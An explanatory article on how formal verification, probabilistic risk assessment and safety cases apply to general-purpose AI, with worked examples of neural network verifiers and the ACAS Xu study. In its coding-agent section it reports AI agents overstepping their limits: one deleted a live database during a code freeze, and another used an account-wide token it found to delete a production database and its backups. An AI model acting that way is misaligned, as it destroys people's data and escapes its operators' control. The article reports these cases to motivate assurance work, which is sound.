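# Formal verification, safety cases and probabilistic risk assessment for general-purpose AI

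## What are the three methods, and what kind of answer does each give?

Engineers use formal verification, probabilistic risk assessment and safety cases to justify trust in a system before people depend on it. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do, for every input the statement covers. A probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, lists the ways harm can happen and estimates the likelihood and severity of each. A safety case is a document that argues step by step, citing evidence for each claim, that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting.

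Aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries have relied on these methods for decades. Researchers, governments and AI developers now want to use them on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, so their uses aren't fixed when they are built. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

### Assurance, hazard, risk, specification

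Assurance means both justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use and the work that produces that confidence. The use matters because the same database program can be safe enough for a school timetable but not for a hospital's drug records.

A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm. A password that lets someone delete everything, stored in a file on a laptop, is a hazard even if no data is lost for years. Risk combines how probable harm is with how bad it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety in technical standards. It contrasts this with the definition in ISO 31000, a general management standard, where risk is any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including welcome effects.

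A specification is a precise statement, in logic or mathematics, of what a system must or must not do. A person can follow the instruction "Be careful with customer data", but nobody can prove that a system meets it. "No record leaves the customer table unless the log holds an approval for that record" is close to a specification, once someone defines "record", "leaves" and "approval".

### What a neural network computes

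General-purpose models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions that take numbers as input and produce numbers as output. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) begins with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number $x$, computes $2x + 1$, and then applies $\max(0, \cdot)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An input of 3 gives 7, and an input of −4 gives −7 after the first step and 0 after the second.

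The function $\max(0, \cdot)$ is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and the multiplier 2 is a weight. Larger networks arrange many such units in layers. Each unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by its own weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through ReLU or a similar function. Without that last step, any number of layers would reduce to a single layer of multiplications and additions, whose graph is flat. ReLU lets the graph bend, and with enough units such a network can approximate any continuous function.

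A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets a model's weights. It adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists 175 billion parameters (weights and constants) for GPT-3, a model from 2020, and 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3, from 2024. Each step is school arithmetic, but no engineer can tell from the weights how the whole model will behave. According to *Verification of neural networks*, from the French research institute CEA-List, a main difference from conventional software is that the calculations are very large and have no obvious link to the result. A reviewer can search ordinary code for the line that deletes a file, but a model's weights contain no such line.

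A language model is a network whose output is a list of probabilities. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, gives the example "The capital of Germany is". For the next token the model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" one smaller still. The final layer produces a score $z_a$ for each token $a$ in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

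$$P(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only those three words, and Berlin scored 5, Bonn 2 and Paris 0. Softmax then gives them probabilities of about 94.6, 4.7 and 0.6 per cent. Operators can flatten the distribution by raising a setting called temperature, which divides all the scores before softmax. At a temperature of 2, Berlin falls to about 77 per cent and Paris rises to about 6, ten times its earlier share. Hohm notes that some flattening is useful because the text is otherwise dull.

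The software around the model writes a sentence by picking a token according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and running the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

If the software picks tokens at random, the same request can produce different outputs, so a single good result proves little. Always picking the most likely token removes that randomness, but it does not help predict the output for a request that nobody has tried. Also, because $e^z$ is never zero, softmax gives every token some probability, and therefore every possible text, including a command that wipes a database. That probability may be extremely small, but it is zero only if something outside the network, such as a rule that discards unlikely tokens, makes it zero.

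### One job or many

Engineers have put neural networks into components with a single fixed job. Albarghouthi's example is a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. One property to prove is that the network outputs a right turn if another aircraft approaches from the left. The inputs are a short list of measurements and the outputs are a short list of manoeuvres, and an expert can say which outputs are unacceptable for which inputs.

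A general-purpose model has no such list. *Foundations of Large Language Models* shows one model checking a sentence's grammar and translating it into Chinese, with only the wording of the request changed. Albarghouthi calls proof of full correctness unrealistic for such tasks because nobody can define them mathematically, which is why people use trained networks for them. Researchers can still try to prove particular properties, such as that a small change to the input does not change the output.

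A system can be complicated without being general-purpose. A self-driving car is complicated, but its only job is driving, and its makers can state where and in what weather it is meant to drive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that over 100 participants discussed at a meeting in May 2026, classes self-driving cars as narrow systems and excludes them. Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing standards for managing AI risk mostly address narrow systems of this sort, and that stating the intended use is a key early step in safety work. Even this early step is hard for a model that can both draft contracts and run code.

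A proof or an estimate can be about a model or about the system built around it. Bengio and colleagues call GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, because ChatGPT combines models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers also build "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan, pursue goals and act on the world. An agent is a system of this kind, in which some of the model's text goes to other programs as commands. Much of the software around the model is ordinary code that people wrote and can read, so a method that fails on the model may still work on that code.

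### A theorem, a probability, an argument

Formal verification gives a theorem about every input in a set. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces the proof of programs to three articles, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare in 1969. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, set out to prove statements of the form "if the initial values satisfy one relation, the final values satisfy another". Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, abbreviated this to $P\,\{Q\}\,R$, where $P$ is what holds before the program $Q$ runs and $R$ is what holds afterwards.

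Hoare's example is a program that divides $x$ by $y$ through repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder $r = x$ and a quotient $q = 0$. As long as $y$ is no larger than $r$, it subtracts $y$ from $r$ and adds 1 to $q$. For 17 divided by 5, the remainder goes from 17 to 12, 7 and then 2, and the quotient ends at 3. The theorem is that when the program finishes, $x = r + y \times q$ and $r$ is smaller than $y$. Testing can confirm this only for the pairs tried, such as 17 and 5, but the proof covers every pair of non-negative whole numbers.

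It also shows how literally one has to read a theorem. With $y = 0$ the program subtracts zero forever and never finishes, but the theorem is still true because Hoare's formula concerns only runs that finish. He said this explicitly, and also said that the proof assumes that the compiler, which translates the program for the machine, is correct and that the hardware works as its designers intended. For a neural network $f$, the corresponding theorem has the form "for every input $x$ in the set $X$, the output $f(x)$ lies in the set $Y$", and the same questions arise about what $X$ leaves out.

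A PRA produces a probability with an uncertainty range. The method took shape in the 1970s in studies of nuclear reactors, where engineers needed figures for accidents too rare to count. A typical result might be "about 1 in 10,000 per year, and with 90 per cent confidence between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000". The range matters because two systems can have the same central estimate even when the analysts know one well and are close to guessing about the other. The result is meaningful only when compared with a limit. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for an AI system, under which the risk becomes unacceptable when the probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches 1 in 10 million per year. The weak point of a PRA is its list of scenarios, because the total leaves out any route to harm that nobody thought of.

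A safety case gives its answer as an argument that a reviewer can challenge. Safety cases became a legal requirement in parts of British industry after major accidents, including the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope in which the case applies. The system is presumed unsafe until someone shows otherwise. Rushby (2015) observes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that ordinary standards essentially list the evidence a developer must produce. A safety case adds the requirement that the developer explain why this evidence is enough. A reviewer can then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence.

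The three answers fail in different ways. If a system with a correct proof fails, the cause lies outside what the theorem covers, such as an input beyond the specified set, a hardware fault, or a specification that omitted something people cared about. An accident in the first year doesn't logically disprove a probabilistic risk estimate of 1 in 10,000 per year, but it is a reason to recheck the calculation. A safety case's argument can fail without any accident, for example when a reader notices that the tests were run on an older version of the software.

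### One method inside another

Organisations can usually combine the three methods, because a safety case can include both theorems and probabilities. In Buhl and colleagues' scheme, the objective can be a numerical limit on risk, and the evidence can include verification results. A proof can also inform a PRA. If a theorem rules out one route to harm, the analyst may assign that branch a probability close to zero, but not exactly zero, because the proof's assumptions might fail.

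A safety case states the assumptions behind a proof as further claims, each with its own evidence. Hoare's proof, for example, assumes that the compiler and hardware work correctly, so a safety case would need evidence that they do. It would also need evidence that the specification captured what people meant by "safe". No theorem can establish this, which is why the proof is only one part of the written argument.

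### A coding agent and a database

Suppose a company gives a coding agent access to its production database, the live database that holds customer records. The agent runs on a general-purpose model, and it writes and runs commands to carry out requests that staff type in plain English. An approval gate, which is a short conventional program between the agent and the database, blocks any deletion until a staff member approves it. The company also keeps backups from which it can restore lost records. Its managers want to be able to claim that the agent will not destroy data.

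The worry is realistic. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, and wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss at a rental management platform.

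The hosting provider in the PocketOS case, Railway, later recovered the data. Writing on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine that was valid for the entire account, and used it to send a delete command to Railway's programming interface. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's dashboard, the web page where they manage their databases, but no time to undo one made through the programming interface. The backups looked lost as well. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes.

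For the invented company, the claim "it will not destroy data" has to take a different form for each method:

- As a theorem: for every sequence of commands that the agent can send, and every state the database can be in, the gate lets a deletion through only if a member of staff has approved that deletion.
- As a probability: the chance that the agent causes a permanent loss of customer records in one year of use is about 1 in 10,000, with a 90 per cent range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. (The figures are placeholders.)
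- As the top line of a safety case: this version of the agent, with this access, is safe enough to work on this database for the next twelve months, because the gate stops unapproved deletions, staff refuse the harmful ones, and the backups restore whatever slips through.

These are three different claims. For example, an employee might approve the deletion of the whole customer table, and the company might then restore every record from last night's backup. The theorem would still hold, and the event would not count towards the probability because no loss was permanent. But the safety case includes the claim that staff refuse harmful deletions, and the approval would show that claim to be false.

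## How is a property of a neural network proved?

Engineers want to prove that a neural network $f$ gives an output meeting some condition for every input in a set $X$. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that, in practice, programs called verifiers search for an input in $X$ that breaks the condition. The property is proved if the verifier shows that no such input can exist. Any input it finds is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once.

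The most widely studied property is local robustness. Suppose a network labels an image $x_0$ correctly, and let $X$ be all the images within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of it. The network is locally robust at $x_0$ if it gives every image in $X$ the same label as $x_0$. A proof of this is a certificate of robustness for that image. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, notes that small disturbances can come from noisy sensors as well as from attackers, and that most tools handle only local problems of this sort because the general problem is so hard.

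A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds, and complete if it always proves or disproves the property given enough time. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. Much of the research in this field is about making verifiers return "unknown" less often without making them too slow.

### A network with two units

A very small network is enough to show how the main methods work. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

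$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

Suppose an engineer wants to prove three properties: $y \le 3.5$, $y \le 2.5$ and $y \le 1.5$. The engineer can start by trying a few inputs. The inputs (0, 0) and (−1, 1) both give $y = 0$. The input (1, 0) gives $1 + 1 = 2$, which disproves $y \le 1.5$. But no number of trials can prove the other two properties.

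### Treating each unit as two cases

A ReLU unit has only two modes: active, when it passes on a positive number, and inactive, when it outputs 0. Once the mode of every unit is fixed, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and finding the maximum of a linear formula is easy. Two units have four combinations of modes:

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Formula for $y$ | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | $(x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1$ | 2 |
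| active | inactive | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |
| inactive | active | $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

Every input falls into one of these rows, so the true maximum of $y$ is 2. That proves $y \le 3.5$ and $y \le 2.5$.

Each extra unit doubles the number of combinations, so a network with 300 units has $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, too many for any computer to check. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of them with an algorithm that extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding numbers that satisfy many linear equations and limits at once. The name is short for "ReLU with Simplex".

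Reluplex gives each unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output. Linear equations connect these variables to the neighbouring layers. The engineer adds limits on the network's inputs and the negation of the property to be proved. The algorithm then searches for values that satisfy all of these constraints and the ReLU rule, though a unit's two variables may break that rule temporarily during the search.

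Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two hidden units whose output equals its input. The question is whether some input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All the variables start at 0, and the search goes as follows:

1. The output is too low, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5. To keep the equations true, it also raises the outgoing value of one hidden unit to 0.5.
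2. That unit now breaks the ReLU rule, because 0 goes in and 0.5 comes out. The algorithm raises the incoming value to 0.5.
3. The equations then force the network's input to 0.5 and the other unit's incoming value to −0.5. The other unit outputs 0, as it should.

All the constraints now hold, so 0.5 is a solution, and the algorithm found it without considering the modes separately. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only if repairs to that unit keep failing, and the limit in the experiments was five repairs. The algorithm also keeps tightening each variable's range of possible values. If a unit's incoming value can't be negative, the unit must be active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10 per cent of the units was often enough for the ranges to determine the modes of all the others.

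Katz and colleagues proved that this procedure is both sound and complete, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Exact fractions were too slow for large networks, so the program used floating-point numbers, which computers round off. They measured the accumulated rounding error at intervals and reset the equations when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee soundness. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), one of the successors to *Reluplex*, applies the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

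### Bounding the output instead

Calculating an upper bound on $y$, which is a number that $y$ cannot exceed, takes less computation than finding its exact maximum. If the bound is below the limit in the property, the property holds. If the bound is above the limit, the result is "unknown", because the true maximum may still be below the limit.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest version. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, their sum and difference each lie between −2 and 2. After ReLU, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 2, so $y$ is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove even that $y \le 3.5$.

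The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent. $h_1$ can reach 2 only if $x_2$ is 1, and $h_2$ can reach 2 only if $x_2$ is −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once. In deeper networks these errors build up from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this while testing a way to split a verifier's work between two processors, which required intervals for some of the intermediate steps. In a digit-recognition network with six layers of 256 units, the final bounds differed by more than 700 from those of the better method. They were still sound, but bounds that far off are unlikely to prove anything useful.

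The better method replaces each ReLU with straight lines. On the range from −2 to 2, the graph of ReLU is flat at 0 and then rises to 2. A straight line from the point (−2, 0) to the point (2, 2) never falls below it, so

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{z + 2}{2} \quad \text{for } -2 \le z \le 2.$$

Applying this to both units gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1 + x_2 + 2}{2} + \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 2}{2} = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

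Keeping the formula in terms of the original inputs lets the $x_2$ terms cancel, which improves the bound from 4 to 3. This proves $y \le 3.5$, but $y \le 2.5$ is still unknown. The remaining gap comes from the straight line. At the input (1, 0), for example, the line allows each unit an output of 1.5, when its real output is 1.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned this idea into a general method called CROWN. For a unit whose incoming value $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the upper line is

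$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u}{u - l}(z - l).$$

Each unit also gets a lower line, $\alpha z$, where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN starts at the output and works backwards through the layers, replacing each unit with one of its two lines. To find an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line for units with a positive weight and the lower line for units with a negative weight. This leaves a linear formula in the inputs, whose maximum is easy to calculate.

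Zhang and colleagues showed that the same approach works for smooth functions that some networks use in place of ReLU. CROWN produced a certificate for a network of over 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes $\alpha$ of the lower lines to tighten the bound. Because every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, a poor choice makes the bound looser but never false.

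Interval arithmetic, CROWN and α-CROWN are all sound and incomplete. Choosing better lines can tighten the bounds only up to a limit. Together with the two lower limits $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge 0$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge z$, the upper line encloses a triangle. The online guide *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* explains that this triangle is the tightest possible convex enclosure (one without dents) of a single ReLU. To get tighter bounds, a verifier has to analyse several units together or go back to splitting them into cases.

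### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines quickly computed bounds with case splits. The verifier first bounds the whole problem. If the bound isn't tight enough to settle the property, the verifier picks a unit, splits the problem into one case where the unit is active and one where it is inactive, and bounds each case separately. It keeps splitting only the cases that are still undecided.

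For the property $y \le 2.5$, the two-unit network works out like this:

1. The bound on the whole problem is 3, which is too high. The verifier splits on $h_1$.
2. Where $h_1$ is inactive, $y = h_2$, which is at most $(x_1 - x_2 + 2)/2$, and therefore at most 2. This piece is finished.
3. Where $h_1$ is active, $y = (x_1 + x_2) + h_2$. Using the upper line for $h_2$ gives $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1$, which can still reach 3. The verifier splits this piece on $h_2$.
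4. If $h_2$ is active, $y = 2x_1 \le 2$. If it is inactive, $y = x_1 + x_2 \le 2$. Both pieces are finished.

The proof needed three final pieces instead of the four rows in the earlier table. That is a small saving here, but in a large network one good bound can remove an enormous number of combinations. The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Upper bound on $y$ | $y \le 3.5$ | $y \le 2.5$ | $y \le 1.5$ |
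|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | true | unknown | unknown |
| Branch and bound | 2 | true | true | false |

Branch and bound also disproves $y \le 1.5$. In the piece where both units are active, the formula $2x_1$ reaches its maximum of 2 at $x_1 = 1$, so the verifier can return the input (1, 0) as a counterexample.

After a split, each piece contains only some of the inputs, and the bound should take that into account. Suppose the engineer wants the smallest value of $y$ where both units are active. In that piece $y = 2x_1$, which would reach −2 if $x_1$ could be −1. But both units are active only if $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$. Adding these conditions gives $2x_1 \ge 0$, so the smallest value is 0.

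Original CROWN has no way to use such conditions. Older verifiers passed them to a general-purpose solver, which was slow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, instead build them into the bound with adjustable multipliers. In the example, their method would look at the expression

$$2x_1 - \beta_1(x_1 + x_2) - \beta_2(x_1 - x_2),$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are zero or positive. Neither of the sums in brackets is negative in this piece, so the expression is never larger than $y$, and its minimum over all the inputs is a valid lower bound. With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$ everything cancels, and the bound is exactly 0. Any other non-negative multipliers also give a true bound, so the program can stop adjusting them at any point and remain sound.

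Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete. Plain CROWN with splitting is sound but not complete, because some combinations of modes are impossible. For example, no input can make $x_1$ positive and $x_1 + 1$ negative. A verifier that ignores the split conditions may keep producing a bound for such an empty piece and never rule it out.

How tight the bounds are also matters for realistic networks. Wang and colleagues tested a small convolutional network for reading handwritten digits on 1,000 images. A CROWN-type method on its own certified 15.8 per cent of them, while β-CROWN with branch and bound certified 72.7 per cent, in an average of 7 seconds. Attacks on the same network showed that no method could have certified more than 73.2 per cent, so CROWN's low figure was mostly due to its loose bounds.

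### The aircraft collision-avoidance study

The best-known application is ACAS Xu, which Katz and colleagues used to test Reluplex. ACAS Xu is a system for drones that advises turns to avoid other aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 neural networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, to imitate the table.

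Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLU units in six layers. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. It chooses which network to use based on the previous advice and how soon the two aircraft will be at the same height.

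Earlier checks of the system relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues wanted proofs about every input in a range, so they wrote ten properties in terms of the inputs and scores. One is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. They defined "straight ahead and approaching" as a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, an angle within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, almost exactly opposite headings, and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second for the two aircraft.

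| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 ran out of time |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs |
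| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proof |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proof |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | ran out of time |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | counterexample |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proof |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proof |

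In total, the checks produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and 5 ended without an answer. Checking property 4, which covers a narrow range of inputs, took about five minutes per network on average. Property 6 covers a much larger region, and checking it on a single network took 50 hours. Katz and colleagues also tested five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about these networks, with a limit of four hours each. The best of them solved three, and Reluplex solved all eight.

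The counterexamples revealed a problem with the network in one case and with the property in another. For property 8, the network disagreed with the original table. Signs of this had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, Katz and colleagues judged the networks' behaviour acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The property needed correcting because it ruled out behaviour that people were willing to accept.

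They also tested local robustness at five input points of one network. At three of them, the advice stayed the same when every input value could shift by up to 0.1, the largest change they tried. At the other two, it stayed the same for shifts of up to 0.025, but Reluplex found a shift of at most 0.05 that changed it.

### Randomised smoothing

All the methods so far depend on the internal structure of the network, and the computation they need grows quickly with its size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analyses a technique that needs no access to the network's internals. It works with any classifier $f$, a model that assigns each input to a class. To classify an image, the technique makes many copies of it, adds different random noise to each, uses $f$ to label them all, and returns the most common label. This voting procedure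 is a new classifier, $g$, called the smoothed classifier.

The noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation for each number in the image. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives a noisy copy the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ gives the same answer for every change to the image smaller than

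$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 99 per cent of the curve lies to the left of 2.326, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.326$. By symmetry, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.326$. If $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, then

$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\,(2.326 + 2.326) \approx 1.16.$$

The radius is an ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every number in the image. Cohen and colleagues note that, for colour values from 0 to 255, a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

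The proof asks how bad things could get. When someone changes an image, the cloud of noisy copies around it moves too. All that is known about $f$ is that it gives label $A$ to at least 99 per cent of the original cloud. Of all the classifiers that fit this description, the one that loses the most votes for $A$ has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two labels. For a change of size $d$, the share of votes for $A$ is then at least

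$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the reverse of $\Phi^{-1}$ and turns a position back into a probability. In the example, a change of size 1.0 could reduce the share from 99 to about 63 per cent, and $A$ would still win. At 1.16 it could fall to 50 per cent, and the guarantee ends. Nothing in this argument depends on how $f$ works, so it applies to a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

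The guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues instead use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most common label, and then 100,000 new copies to find a value that $p_A$ exceeds with 99.9 per cent confidence. If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get that label, for instance, they can use 0.99 as the value. The copies may be unrepresentative, so there is up to a 0.1 per cent chance that the certificate is wrong. A company that certified 10,000 images this way could expect up to ten false certificates. A complete verifier running with exact arithmetic has no such error rate.

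Certifying a large radius also takes many samples, because even if every sample agrees, we can't conclude that $p_A$ is exactly 1. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ takes about 100,000 samples in the best case.

The theorem covers only $g$. The original network $f$ may still change its answer when someone alters a few pixels. An operator who wants the guarantee has to use the voting procedure for every decision, which means running the network many times. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, and a full certificate took 110 seconds. The procedure can also decline to answer if the vote is close, and an attacker may be able to cause this.

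Noise also reduces accuracy. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothed classifier labelled 67 per cent of the ImageNet photographs correctly, and 49 per cent both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, it labelled 44 per cent correctly, and 12 per cent both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 3.0. These results were notable at the time because no other certified method had worked on ImageNet. Ordinary smoothing certifies only a ball, which extends equally in every direction. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work on other shapes and several negative results about the method's limits.

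### From a theorem to behaviour in use

A theorem of this kind covers only the inputs in $X$. The proof about an approaching intruder applies at 1,600 feet but not at 2,000 feet. For local robustness, $X$ surrounds one image, so certificates for 1,000 test images don't cover a new photograph. Someone has to run the verifier on the new photograph or argue separately that it resembles the test images.

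Robustness is also different from correctness. If a network mistakes a lorry for a bridge, a certificate around that image guarantees that it will make the same mistake for every similar image. Suppose the model in the invented company's coding agent responds to a certain request by deleting a table, and the company has such a certificate around that request. The certificate would guarantee that slightly different inputs also lead to a deletion. To prove that the agent does no harm, someone would first have to write down what counts as harm, which is a separate and harder problem.

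Fink and colleagues distinguish static properties, which relate one input to one output, from properties of a feedback loop, where each output affects the next input. The ten ACAS Xu properties are all static, so they concern only the advice at one moment. But the system is meant to prevent collisions, and whether it does depends on a long series of decisions and on how the aircraft moves.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines the full control loop for the same family of networks. To make the conditions as favourable as possible, it assumes perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The method rounds positions, angles and speeds to a grid, so the number of situations is finite. It then starts from every near-collision, defined as less than 500 feet apart at the same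 height, and works backwards one second at a time. If any path leads back to a starting point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the system has failed to keep them separated.

The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these cases on the original networks without rounding, and the near-collisions still happened. In one, the drone was moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it when the system turned it back into danger. Random simulation rarely finds such cases. With both aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 near-collisions on average. When the height difference was changing, most batches of 1.5 million contained none.

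They did prove a narrower claim. If the drone flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the system with rounded inputs always avoids a near-collision under the same ideal conditions. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It doesn't automatically extend to the networks without rounding, but an engineer could build the rounding into the real system, and the proof would then apply to that system as long as the other assumptions hold.

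Proofs that cover a whole working system are still uncommon. Newcomb (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and found that limited testing in real settings was a persistent gap. A coding agent has the same kind of feedback loop as the drone, because each command can change the database and the reply becomes part of the model's next input. A proof that no single command deletes more than one record would not rule out a thousand commands in a row emptying the table.

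## How large a network can be verified, and what sets the limit?

Researchers compare verifiers each year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run every tool on machines of equal cost. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 sets of questions (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The report on the 2026 competition lists 13 tools and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

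The main track in 2026 had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines the CROWN bounds with branch and bound, answered 94 per cent of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came a close second. Two researchers built it in two months, mostly by having the AI coding tool Claude Code write it. These are some of the winner's results:

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unanswered |
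|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have become much faster since the ACAS Xu study, in which one property took 50 hours. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of about two minutes per question.

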